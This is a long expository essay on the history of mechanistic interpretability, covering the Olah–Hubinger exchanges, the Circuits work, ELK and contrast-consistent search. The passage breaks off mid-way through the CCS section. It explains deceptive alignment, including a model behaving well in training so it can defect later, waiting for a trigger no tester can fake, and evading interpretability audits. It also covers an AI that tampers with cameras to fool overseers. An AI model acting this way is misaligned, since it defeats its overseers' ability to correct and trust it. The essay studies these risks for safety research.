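# Mechanistic interpretability as a meeting ground for theory-first and empirical alignment researchers

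## The two groups of researchers, and what a shared language would look like

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks. A neural network consists mostly of numbers, which a training procedure, rather than an engineer, adjusts little by little until the network's outputs score well on some task. The finished network may translate Finnish or write working code without anyone, including the people who trained it, knowing what steps it goes through. Interpretability researchers study the numbers to find those steps. The term also refers to the community of people who do this work.

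Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Two kinds of alignment researcher came to mechanistic interpretability. Theory-first researchers reason about future AI systems from arguments or mathematics, before or without experimenting on present ones. Empirical researchers start with experiments on existing neural networks and use the results to choose the next question. Both groups wanted to see inside networks, but for different reasons. They may have built a shared language, come to agree, or produced a third group that neither quite recognises. Eight cases from 2019 to 2026 bear on which of these happened.

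### What each group counts as a good argument

The best-known organization doing theory-first work is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Theory-first writers include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger. To make a good argument in this tradition, a researcher defines terms, states the conditions under which something would go wrong, and works out what a capable system would then have reason to do. The argument concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so a critic cannot refute it by pointing out that no current model behaves that way. The critic has to show that a condition cannot hold or that a step does not follow.

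Empirical alignment research mostly happens in the safety teams of AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and in small research groups around them. Owain Evans trains language models on narrow tasks and studies what else they learn. Collin Burns, at OpenAI, tested how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Chris Olah studied the internals of trained image classifiers to see how they worked. Empirical researchers are convinced by an effect that other people can reproduce, that persists when the model or dataset changes, and that a more mundane explanation can't account for.

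Physics has had a similar division between theorists and experimenters for a century, but their standards for believing a result are more alike than they look. Both trust what persists when they vary the conditions or assumptions behind it. In *Trading Zone* (1997), Peter Galison observes that experimenters come to believe in an effect when they change the sample, shift the temperature and still find it. Theorists come to believe in an object when they change one assumption after another and cannot get rid of it, as happened with black holes.

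Suspicion widened the gap. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that until recently most academics wrote alignment off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their wariness to how you feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". From the other side, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI complains in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* that the two communities lacked shared concepts. Machine learning researchers expected people to specify goals through reward functions, so even the idea of instructing an AI in plain English produced "a kind of type error". Alignment researchers found their objections nitpicky, and wasted time and sometimes confused themselves by rewording ideas to suit them. The essay does credit machine learning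 researchers with pushing for precision and for knowledge of the existing literature.

This account comes from one side. It also describes the divide between alignment and mainstream machine learning, which is not quite the same as the divide between theory-first and empirical alignment research, though much of the friction is the same.

Many people belong to both groups, so it is safer to apply the labels to pieces of work than to people. For example, Christiano supplied one of the distinctions in the 2019 argument below, and he had also worked with Jan Leike on experiments that trained agents from human judgements of their behaviour. Leike commented on drafts of the 2019 paper.

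### The 2019 argument for deceptive alignment

The theory-first case for looking inside networks rests largely on one argument, which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out with MIRI's support in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The paper starts by defining an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective the system itself explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it runs no search, though the person who designed it was one. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, so one system could be an optimiser while another with identical behaviour is not.

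Training is a search through possible settings of a network's numbers, and it could produce a network that is itself an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser. The base objective is the score that the training procedure uses, while the mesa-objective is whatever the network's own search uses. Programmers write the base objective but don't directly control the mesa-objective. Suppose that training rewards an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and every door happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would both get full marks, but they would behave differently in a maze with blue doors.

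The misalignment described so far involves no deception. The next step is for the network to learn about its own situation. With enough varied training, the network will probably have to represent the base objective somewhere. Training may build it into the network's own objective, which is the hoped-for outcome, or may only add it to the network's model of the world and leave the old objective unchanged. The network could learn about the base objective gradually, because each piece of information about it helps the network score better. It could also learn from its input data. For example, an agent that forecasts technology share prices might receive data on current AI methods and infer from them what is happening to it.

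If the network's objective extends beyond the next update, the network has a reason to score well in training, because scoring well prevents updates that would change that objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B. It will run five episodes, and the first two are training. If it goes to B during training, an update makes it go to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, no update follows, and it can go to B in the remaining three. This hypothesised case, in which a model behaves well in training because it has other aims and knows it is being trained, is called deceptive alignment.

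The argument needs three conditions. First, the model's objective must extend across updates; otherwise later updates don't affect how well that objective is met, and the model pursues it immediately, where training can correct it. Second, the model must represent the fact that some process is selecting it for a particular objective; otherwise it has no reason to give up anything now. Third, it must predict that the threat of modification will end, because complying forever would not advance its own objective.

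Hubinger and colleagues treat the likelihood of deceptive alignment separately from its possibility, and they give reasons on both sides. Most objectives that fit the training data are wrong elsewhere, so an objective that stops changing early in training is probably a wrong one. It can stop changing because a model that cooperates fully for strategic reasons leaves training nothing to correct. A deceptive model can also be simpler to specify, since it can find out what its trainers want from its environment instead of storing a full description. On the other hand, watching for a chance to defect takes computation that a sincerely aligned model could use for the task. They admit that it is unclear what would produce objectives that extend across training updates, and they call their work, which includes no experiments, "still only speculative".

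If these conditions hold, a deceptively aligned model gives the same outputs as an aligned one on any input that looks like a test. Behavioural tests grade only a model's outputs, so the harm becomes visible only once the model defects. Deceptive models that defect at the wrong moment will get caught, but training then favours the ones with better judgement. It is also hard to make tests indistinguishable from real use. A simulated environment differs from the world in many details, and a model could even wait for something that no tester can fake, such as the prime factors of a famous, very large number.

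Even if training were perfectly disguised, a tester who saw the robot on the grid go to A twice would learn rather little. Suppose the robot cannot tell which episode it is in and heads for B with probability *p* each time. Its expected number of visits to B is *p* + (1 − *p*)*p* + 3*p*(1 − *p*)², where the first two terms cover defection during training and the last covers getting through training unmodified. This is highest at *p* = 5/9, about 0.56. Hubinger and colleagues give about 0.61, but with either figure the robot's best policy is to randomize.

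If being an optimiser depends on which algorithm a network runs, then a method for reading that algorithm from the network's internals could in principle reveal whether it optimises and for what. Hubinger and colleagues wanted such a method and judged that the transparency tools of 2019 fell far short of it. They also worried about using one during training, because the method might have to be better at finding problems than the model is at hiding them.

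### What there is to look at inside a network

Empirical researchers brought tools. Six terms recur below, and one example can illustrate them all. A language model has read "The keys to the cabinet" and must predict whether the next word is "is" or "are".

Weights are numbers that the network learns during training and that stay fixed afterwards. One weight might determine how strongly a signal for "plural" raises the score of "are". Activations are the numbers the network computes from its weights and a particular input, so they change with every sentence. After "The keys to the cabinet", they might contain a pattern that represents a plural subject. An attention head is a component that moves information from one position in a text to another. One head might carry the plural signal from "keys" past the misleading singular "cabinet" to where the verb comes next.

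A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether it can read a particular piece of information from them. For example, a probe trained on activations from a few thousand sentences, each labeled by whether its subject is singular or plural, might learn to classify new sentences the same way. This would show that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

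Researchers test what a component does by intervening on it. In ablation, they switch the component off, for instance by setting its output to zero, and see how the model's behavior changes. If the model now writes "The keys to the cabinet is", the component probably mattered. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a crude ablation can impair many things at once and other components sometimes compensate for the missing one. In activation patching, a more delicate method, researchers replace an internal activation with one from another input and see whether the output changes. If they copy an attention head's output from a run on "The key to the cabinet" into the run on "The keys to the cabinet", and the answer flips from "are" to "is", they have good evidence that the head carries information about grammatical number.

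These operations work for plurals because everyone knows what a plural is. A theory-first researcher wants to apply them to a goal. Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had a formal specification of optimisation against which to check a network, so "objective" was defined in words but had no measurement. A probe for deceptive intent uses the same mathematics as a probe for plurals, but nobody can label its training examples.

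### Galison's trading zone

Galison, a historian of science, asked how people with such different standards manage to work together when he studied twentieth-century physics. Theorists, experimenters and instrument makers had separate journals, separate conferences and increasingly separate doctorates. They often disagreed about which entities existed and about what would prove it. They still understood one another, though by Thomas Kuhn's criteria they should have been talking past each other. Kuhn, the historian and philosopher who popularised the word "paradigm", had argued that scientists with different frameworks cannot fully translate one another's claims.

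Galison's favourite case is the mass of the electron. In the early 1900s four theorists, including Albert Einstein, held incompatible views of what mass was, but all four accepted that laboratory measurements of fast electrons could decide between their theories. One of them, Hendrik Lorentz, did not share a theory of matter with the experimenters. When one set of results went against him, he still took the result seriously, writing that he was "at the end of my Latin".

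Galison uses the term "trading zone" for a place where groups with different beliefs coordinate locally without agreeing overall. In *Trading with the Enemy* (2010), he calls the principle behind it "incomplete coordination". For example, two people who trade a salt shaker for a statuette must agree that the trade is fair, but they don't need to agree on anything else. The statuette may be an ornament to its old owner and a religious object to its new one.

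The trade needs a shared language, and Galison borrowed his account of how one develops from linguists who study contact between peoples. The simplest form is jargon, a few terms in common. A pidgin is a reduced language that people make from two or more others and use only for exchange, and it has no native speakers. A pidgin becomes a creole when it is rich enough for people to grow up speaking it. Galison's example of a scientific creole is biochemistry, since a student can now train as a biochemist without first being a chemist or a biologist.

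One of his cases shows how small the beginning can be. Around 1990, geometers and string theorists were both counting curves of a certain kind on a certain surface, and neither group could understand the other's methods. The physicists got 317,206,375 and the mathematicians got 2,682,549,425. Then the mathematicians fixed a bug in their program and got the physicists' number. At first that number was all the two fields shared, but joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed.

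A shared term can also hide a difference. In the 1960s the theorists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell wrote a two-volume textbook of quantum field theory, with the first volume aimed at experimenters and the second at theorists. The first gives rules for calculation and leaves out most of the proofs. Both volumes use the Greek letter psi, but in the first it stands for the wave function of a single particle, and in the second for a field of operators that create and destroy particles. Readers of the two volumes would predict the same scattering of photons from electrons but have different ideas of what exists.

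Trade can also change how the traders think, and they can exchange methods as well as results. During the Second World War the theorist Julian Schwinger worked on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where engineers taught him to replace a complicated component with a simple equivalent with the same inputs and outputs. He took this method back to pure physics, and by his own account it shaped his work on quantum electrodynamics.

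A jargon may never develop into a creole. Some Korean-English pidgins of the 1950s disappeared when the Korean War ended, and a science that its founders called "neutronics" mostly disappeared too.

Galison's account also covers only some of the ways groups trade. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, with the psychologist Michael Gorman, sort trading zones by whether the parties cooperate or one coerces the other, and by whether they end up with separate cultures or a single one. Galison's case of a new language is cooperation that ends in a single culture. Cooperation can also leave the parties as distinct as before, perhaps because they share only an object, or because a few people learn to converse in the other side's terms without being able to do its work. Where there is coercion, the stronger party may use the weaker party's labour and leave its culture alone, or it may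 replace that culture with its own. A collaboration can move from one type to another, and a large one can contain several.

Funders and employers decide which language a young researcher has to speak, so there is some coercion even in a field that people join voluntarily and are paid well to work in. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* claims that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker in AI safety, "pushed pretty hard" for alignment researchers to engage with machine learning concepts, and treats this as a mistake.

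### Whether there are two groups at all

Trade requires at least two groups, and if many alignment researchers do both theory and experiment, there may be no separate groups to trade. Critics of Galison have developed this objection into a dilemma. If groups share a history, a material culture and a set of practices, they can hardly differ very much, but if they share none of these, they do not resemble scientists working on a common project.

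Galison replies that the subcultures need only be quasi-stable, not pure. Their practices, values and symbols must change little in a given period compared with what stays the same. A university can begin as a seminary and end as a research institution, and people still recognise it as the same university. Galison's test is whether practices occur together, so that someone who uses one method will probably also hold certain views about what counts as proof. This is an empirical question, and he accepts that sometimes they do not. Lord Kelvin, for example, was neither a theorist nor an experimenter in the modern sense, and splitting his work between the two would distort it.

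The reply answers the dilemma reasonably well, because physicists with the same undergraduate training did end up with different standards of demonstration. Not all anthropologists have given up on the analogy that Galison took from them, either; David Zeitlyn used it in 2025 to describe the traditional religion of the Mambila. But the reply makes it necessary to check whether alignment researchers form separate groups, and they do so only in some places. One set of people developed the conceptual vocabulary of 2019, and another developed the tools for taking image classifiers apart. But commenters on *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* objected to its division of the field into camps, and one denied that Anthropic's safety researchers form a monolith. The division is clearer in the early cases, and by 2026 some of the most interesting researchers may be Kelvins.

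Others have already applied Galison's idea of trading zones to AI safety. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* proposes trading zones between basic science, applied science and governance, and a follow-up, *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, makes the sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) central to the trade. At a sociology conference in August 2026, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* described AI safety as a trading zone between universities, companies, nonprofits and governments. These works concern trades between institutions or between science and policy. The application here to mechanistic interpretability, and to two styles of argument within it, appears to be new and so deserves caution.

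### The four questions

The discussion of each case covers what each side brought, what they exchanged, whether their shared terms meant the same thing to both, and whether anyone changed their mind.

The third question needs the most care, because many words in mechanistic interpretability, like Bjorken and Drell's psi, have more than one meaning. "Feature" usually means a property of the input that a network represents, but one researcher may use it for a direction in the activations and another for a concept a person would recognise. Even "mechanistic" has four meanings in current use.

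The table gives the answers that would point to each outcome.

| Outcome | What each side brought | What they exchanged | Shared words | Changed minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pidgin | Separate problems and methods, which stay separate | Results and tools, without the reasons behind them | A few, which each side explains differently when pressed | Few, and on local points |
| Creole | Contributions that become hard to tell apart | Whole problems and methods, which newcomers learn as one subject | A full vocabulary with settled meanings | Hardly needed: newcomers never held the older views |
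| Agreement | Different beliefs at the start | Reasons as well as results | The same meaning and the same test for applying it | People give up a belief they had stated and say what moved them |
| Separate community | Newcomers bring problems of their own | Little that goes back to either older group | Meanings that neither older group would accept | Few, since members answer mainly to one another |

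A real case can fit two rows. A creole and a separate community are especially hard to tell apart in their early years, because both have newcomers who learned the subject directly and owe little to either older group. The difference is whether the older groups can still use what the newcomers produce. Agreement is the hardest of the four to establish. It requires a record of what someone believed before and after the exchange, and some reason to think the exchange changed their view, since in most of these years the models were also changing fast enough to do so.

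## The 2019 exchange between Chris Olah and Evan Hubinger

In November 2019, Evan Hubinger posted an essay called *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* on the AI Alignment Forum. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do whatever humans can.) Hubinger had argued earlier that year that a network might learn to hide its aims. His essay describes how AI safety looked to Olah, an experimentalist, and opens with a disclaimer that everything in it is Hubinger's interpretation of what Olah believes.

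Olah led OpenAI's Clarity team, which studied the insides of image classifiers. He had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. After university, Hubinger did theoretical work with Christiano at OpenAI, then joined MIRI as a full-time researcher.

In a comment under Hubinger's post, Olah called it a pretty accurate description of his views. His one correction was about credit, and he wrote that if the ideas seemed new to alignment researchers, the novelty came from "a separate intellectual community loosely clustered around Distill", an online journal he had founded for explaining machine learning. Not all members of that community shared his views on safety.

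### Four uses for interpretability

Olah considered auditing the most important use of interpretability. Developers would inspect a model before release to see what it had learned, and if it had learned a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, they would discard it and train another. Hubinger calls this a mulligan, the golfer's term for a free second shot. Ideally, developers would inspect models throughout development.

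The Clarity team used an auditing game to measure its progress toward audits that find problems reliably. One researcher alters an image classifier, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher gets only the altered network and has to work out exactly what the first one changed. The second may use interpretability tools but may not look at the network's mistakes. Olah hoped that people who could win this game reliably would also be better at catching alignment failures.

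The game is only partly adversarial. A colleague picks the flaw and can make it obscure, but the network does nothing to protect it, and the auditor knows it exists. About a year later Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher who reviewed the essay for the forum, asked there how well the auditors had been doing, but nobody replied to him on the forum. Other researchers later adapted the game to language models with planted goals.

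The next use was deliberate design. Machine learning researchers mostly improved their models by trial and error against benchmarks, and Olah wanted them to understand why a model worked and use that understanding to build the next one. He also expected attitudes to change. People who have only seen bridges built by piling up wood don't know what to worry about in a bigger bridge, but once they have seen a structural analysis, they will notice when one is missing. To staff the field, he proposed recruiting neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study circuits.

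Using interpretability to guide model design worried alignment researchers, because people who understand AI better may also build powerful AI sooner. Olah granted that they probably would. He thought the effect depended on whether design based on understanding could beat automated search over designs. If it could, AI would arrive faster but in a form that was easier to align. If it couldn't, interpretability would bring neither the speedup nor this benefit. A forum member called Raemon suggested a worse possibility, that moderately well understood designs might reach general intelligence without being reliable enough to align. Olah replied that trial and error and automated search were very hard to beat, so he expected interpretability to be useful for other purposes well before it sped up AI development. As an example, he described elsewhere in the comments how his team had studied one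 classifier at length and concluded that adding neurons at a particular spot might help. Meanwhile, someone else had added layers more or less at random, tried a dozen other tweaks and got much better results.

Olah's third use was to give a model feedback on how it reaches an answer as well as on the answer, much as a teacher asks students to show their work. Developers would include what their tools reveal in the training score. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an earlier article by Olah and others, had warned that a model optimised to look right in the article's interface might end up "fooling us". Hubinger saw a use for this kind of feedback in theory-first proposals where an overseer, perhaps a human with AI assistants, supervises a model during training. The Clarity team was working on "model diffing", a way to compare two networks in terms of high-level concepts, and he suggested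 that an overseer could use it to follow how a model changes between stages of training.

### Microscope AI

The last and most radical use was an alternative to building agents, meaning systems that act in the world to achieve something. Olah observed that alignment researchers talked a lot about avoiding dangerous races, yet seemed to have accepted that somebody would build agents. He proposed that developers instead train a network only to predict data, examine its internals to learn what it had worked out about the world, and then decide for themselves what to do. He called this "microscope AI", a name he credited to his teammate Nick Cammarata. Google Translate, for example, gives its users translations, whereas the corresponding microscope would give them access to all the knowledge of language that Google Translate has picked up. Olah agreed that microscopes would probably lose out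 to agents commercially, and he was mostly betting on his other three uses.

Commenters on evhub's post discussed at length what would make a microscope safe. Gurkenglas argued that an oracle, an AI that answers questions, needs some incentive to give useful answers, whereas a microscope "cannot help but understand". Ofer replied that a microscope also has to be trained, so the only real difference is how people use it afterwards, and the training itself needs to be safe. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thought the important property was that the system never models the consequences of its own outputs, which would rule out manipulation. He considered it an open question whether any training procedure guarantees this property.

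Filan suggested go as a test. Go programs had been stronger than any human for years, and players had learned new opening moves by watching them. As far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about go by looking inside one. He wasn't sure whether anyone had tried hard enough, but he thought a microscope ought to work on go if the idea was promising.

### Whether stronger models are easier to read

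All four uses depend on interpretability still working when models become powerful. Olah expressed his guess as a curve plotting how easily people can interpret a model against its strength.

The interpretability curve starts high, because anyone can read the coefficients of a simple linear regression, and falls as models get more complicated. Olah thought these intermediate models were hard to read because they lacked the capacity to express the concepts they needed and expressed confused ones instead. With more capacity, the concepts become crisper and the curve rises again. As evidence, he said he found InceptionV1, an image classifier, more interpretable than the older and weaker AlexNet. The rise continues until roughly human-level performance. After that, the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien, and the curve falls again, this time permanently.

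Hubinger disagreed about the final fall. He suspected that it only reflected the limits of a human reader, and that an overseer with AI help might keep the curve level or even rising. Ofer asked where AlphaGo Zero, a Go program far better than any human, belonged on the curve. Olah said he could only speculate without examining its internals. He hoped that such a system's abstractions would be very useful to anyone who managed to absorb them, though doing so would take more and more effort.

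A couple of image classifiers are weak evidence for a curve that extends past human ability. Filan objected separately that a network can use human-like concepts that humans still can't recover from it. People easily understand their own concepts, yet neuroscientists can't work out the details of those concepts from the brain's wiring and chemistry. He concluded that a reader of the essay would have to take the researchers' optimism on trust.

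Olah's optimism came from experience more than from any argument about future systems. Ben Pace, one of the forum's administrators, contrasted him with Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher who had tried to understand machine learning systems and made little progress. Olah accepted the description. He had spent about three years on approaches that mostly failed. In 2013, people had told him that nobody would ever really understand vision models. Now they told him that vision models were the easy case and that his approach would fail on language, planning or larger models. He thought some of these worries were reasonable but that the critics kept changing their standard. He also admitted to being "more motivated by aesthetics than optimism".

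### Models that try to deceive the tools

According to the essay, an audit can provide the mulligan as long as the AI isn't actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools, "via deceptive alignment, perhaps". The wording doesn't make clear whether this condition was Olah's or Hubinger's, but it excludes the case that had led Hubinger and colleagues to ask for transparency tools. Audits could still catch a wrong objective that the model isn't hiding, as with the agent that learned to seek red things instead of doors. That would be useful, and auditors who check a model throughout its development might catch a bad objective before the model has learned to hide it.

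An exchange about the word "faithful" shows how much the two standards differed. Olah imagined turning a network into code that people could read. The code might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked whether faithful meant producing the same output for every input or only being right about the important elements. Gabriel Goh of the Clarity team replied with a working definition, that the readable version should be able to replace the original network "with no impact on final accuracy". Under this definition, researchers could round the weights and delete any that made no difference to accuracy.

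This standard is demanding for an image classifier, but it could fail completely for a deceptive model. Suppose a network defects only when it sees the factors of a famous large number. No ordinary test set contains them, so the weights that produce the defection don't affect measured accuracy. A researcher who followed Goh's definition could delete those weights and end up with a readable, apparently faithful account that makes a dangerous network look harmless. Goh was describing work on a vision model and had no reason to plan for this. But the theory-first argument concerns rare inputs, and average accuracy on common inputs is weak evidence of how a network behaves on rare ones.

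Pace approached the same difficulty from computer security. He argued that a little more transparency does not automatically give a little more security, since it is very hard to secure a large program that someone else wrote without security in mind. He asked the Clarity team for a precise claim about how optimisation gets into a system and what would make it possible to find and remove. He conceded that this was not an easy request, and nobody in the thread took it up.

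### Features, circuits and universality

In March 2020 the Clarity team published *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the first article in its Circuits thread, a Distill series on the insides of vision models. *Zoom In* makes three claims. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions in a layer's activations, often single neurons. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously. The third, called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. *Zoom In* labels all three claims as speculative and recalls that one of Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells in 1839 turned out to be badly wrong.

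Their clearest example is a circuit for detecting curves. An early layer of InceptionV1 contains neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron prefers curves in one orientation, and together the neurons cover the whole circle. To compute such a neuron's activation, the network multiplies activations from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results, and replaces a negative total with zero:

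activation = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …)

where each *x* is an earlier activation and each *w* is the weight on it. The same earlier feature can appear at different places in the image, so the weights that connect it to the curve neuron form a grid, five by five in this case. Take an earlier, cruder curve detector with the same orientation. The large positive weights in its grid are themselves arranged in a curve. Each point on that curve amounts to a check for a short piece of edge running in the right direction, and every piece in its proper place raises the total. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path and lower it. For a curve neuron with a different orientation, the pattern of weights is the same but rotated.

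Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Images optimised to activate the neurons contained curves, as did the photographs that activated them most. The neurons responded to artificial curves but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers slowly rotated an image, one neuron's response faded as its neighbour's grew. The weights could be read as a procedure for finding curves, and later neurons used the output where one would expect, such as to detect circles. Finally, the team set all the weights by hand based on its understanding, and the handmade version behaved much like the original.

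This evidence meets the empirical researcher's standard in several ways. The team acknowledged, however, that the tests can't fully exclude some rare second kind of image that also activates the neurons. That possibility hardly matters for curves, but the case for deceptive alignment is almost entirely about rare exceptions of this kind.

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, apparently because the network represents more features than it has neurons. The team called this superposition. It also described its evidence for universality as anecdotal. Curve detectors had appeared in four vision models, but nobody had yet systematically compared features and circuits across models. In a later interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that some low-level vision features also seem to mirror findings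 from neuroscience. If universality turned out to be mostly false, interpretability researchers would have to pick a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

*Zoom In* also proposed judging interpretability research by the standards of natural science. Olah and colleagues thought interpretability resembled what Kuhn called a field without a paradigm, where people agree on neither what to study nor how to judge results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks, while others wanted user studies. A claim about a circuit is falsifiable, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. But such a claim covers only a tiny part of what the network does.

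### Why Olah called it "mechanistic"

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, Olah has confirmed several times that he coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods. In 2020, most people in computer vision used "interpretability" to mean saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's answer. A saliency map might show that a network relied on a dog's snout, but not what the network did with it, and other researchers had begun to doubt whether the maps reliably showed even which pixels mattered. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the term's first public use to the Circuits thread. *Zoom In* uses the adjective in its note on author contributions, which dates Olah's first attempts to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights" to 2018.

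So Olah chose the word to distinguish himself from other experimentalists, not from theory-first researchers, and his choice had nothing to do with deception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how scattered research communities later came together under that label.

An explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability followed in 2021, after several team members had moved to Anthropic. Like the 2019 essay, it compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Olah developed the comparison in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), a talk to AI safety researchers. Features are like a program's variables, activations are like its current state, and the trained weights are like the compiled program, although a network, unlike ordinary software, never had source code.

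### What each side took from the other

Hubinger contributed his account of a threat and a set of proposals that needed a way to see inside models, while Olah contributed methods and the experience of several years of false starts, and believed the problem was hard but solvable. Olah and colleagues thanked both Hubinger and Filan in *Zoom In*, and Hubinger recommended the paper to alignment researchers the day it came out. In his forum post on it, he praised its "specific, concrete, testable claims", on which he thought people might be able to build a field. By mid-2020 the project's public chat channel had more than 300 members.

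Hubinger also used interpretability in his own research. In May 2020 he reviewed eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. *Transparency and AGI safety* (2021), a forum essay by another writer, notes that all eleven seem to need either good interpretability or myopia, meaning that the system pursues nothing beyond its immediate task, to keep a model's learned objective aligned. In August 2021 Hubinger published *Automating Auditing*, a research proposal that starts from Olah's game and would have AI systems do the auditor's job. In 2022 he arranged the transparency tools that alignment might need into a "tech tree", a term from strategy games where each technology unlocks the next. Though he had adopted Olah's test, he still treated deceptive models as an exception to it, and the tree lists reading them as a separate and harder goal than reading honest ones.

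Some theory-first researchers were less interested in transparency. *Transparency and AGI safety* reuses the mulligan metaphor, and in the comments its author asked why more people weren't working on transparency if they agreed it was necessary. One commenter answered that the reason was partly personal fit, and partly that transparency isn't much use until somebody has worked out what to look for. He had already named Christiano as someone who knew a decent amount about the subject but was less interested in it.

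The two sides agreed more on projects than on the meaning of the terms they shared. Both talked about models that fool their inspectors. In Olah's earlier article, a model does this without any plan, because training rewards it for looking good in the interface, whereas a deceptively aligned model does it on purpose. An "audit" could mean a search for a planted flaw or for a hidden aim, and the two men could discuss audits at length without specifying which. Even among experimentalists, "feature" remained loosely defined. Olah told his 2023 audience that he had no compelling definition, that he didn't want to bring human understanding into it, and that in his heart he meant a fundamental unit of the network's computation.

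In the same talk, though, Olah described what he most wanted from safety work in terms a theory-first researcher could have used. He wanted to be able to say that a model would never deliberately do some particular bad thing in any situation it could be in. He hoped to establish this by showing that the model had no features that could take part in doing it deliberately, and he called the aim ambitious and kind of crazy. This standard is much stronger than unchanged accuracy. It can't be credited to Hubinger without some record that Olah thought otherwise in 2019, and the essay and comments contain none.

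Few people reported a change of mind at the time. Raemon wrote that over the past year he had come to see more value in getting AI researchers to understand what they build, and that the essay had helped him flesh out some of his thinking. Filan accepted auditing, design and feedback as good reasons to work on interpretability, but still doubted the case for microscopes and whether inspecting neurons by hand could scale. Hubinger said he had gained a "Chris Olah hat" that he could put on to think as Olah would, in addition to the hats he already had for Christiano and for Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI theorist.

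## Eliciting latent knowledge, and what counts as an explanation

Theory-first researchers soon posed a problem that experimenters took up under the same name. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to make a model report what it knows rather than what a human would believe. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory-first organisation that Christiano founded. A year later, experimenters published a method for extracting knowledge from a language model. Others disputed what the method was extracting, and researchers also began to ask how to tell whether an account of a network's internals is correct.

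### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of these plans are too complicated for a person to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. Extra cameras would help for a while, but a capable enough system might find a plan that gets around them all.

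To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have accounted for the tampering, so that information is somewhere in the network. The obvious way to extract it is to add a second output, a "reporter", which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope its answers stay truthful in cases they can't check.

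Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. Suppose the predictor represents the world as a list of positions and what occupies each one, whereas a person thinks in terms like "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A direct translator searches the list for the diamond and gives its location in the person's terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer. The two disagree only when the footage misleads people, and the training data can't include those cases because nobody could label them correctly. If a labeller makes a mistake, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces the mistake.

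ARC treats such problems as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a situation where it fails. The situation can be simplified and unlikely, but not contradictory or physically impossible. For the vault, the breaker assumes that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which. Christiano and colleagues accept that real models will be messier, but they see no reason why that would make honest reporting easier.

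ARC hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, or at least to learn why the problem was hard. It also ran a contest for proposals. *ELK prize results* gives an honourable mention to a strategy that compares two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. A human simulator has to answer the same way in both, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers vary with what is happening in the world.

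### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known experimental answer came from a team led by Collin Burns, then at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a pattern that knowledge should follow even when nobody can supply the right answers. The pattern they used was that if a statement is true, its negation is false. Few other things inside a language model seemed likely to follow it.

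Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts by writing out both answers to each question: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run the model on both texts and record its activations. They subtract the average activation for the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that a probe can't succeed merely by reading the last word. Then they train a linear probe to output a probability that each text is true. If *p*⁺ is its output for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ its output for the "No" text, training minimises

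loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

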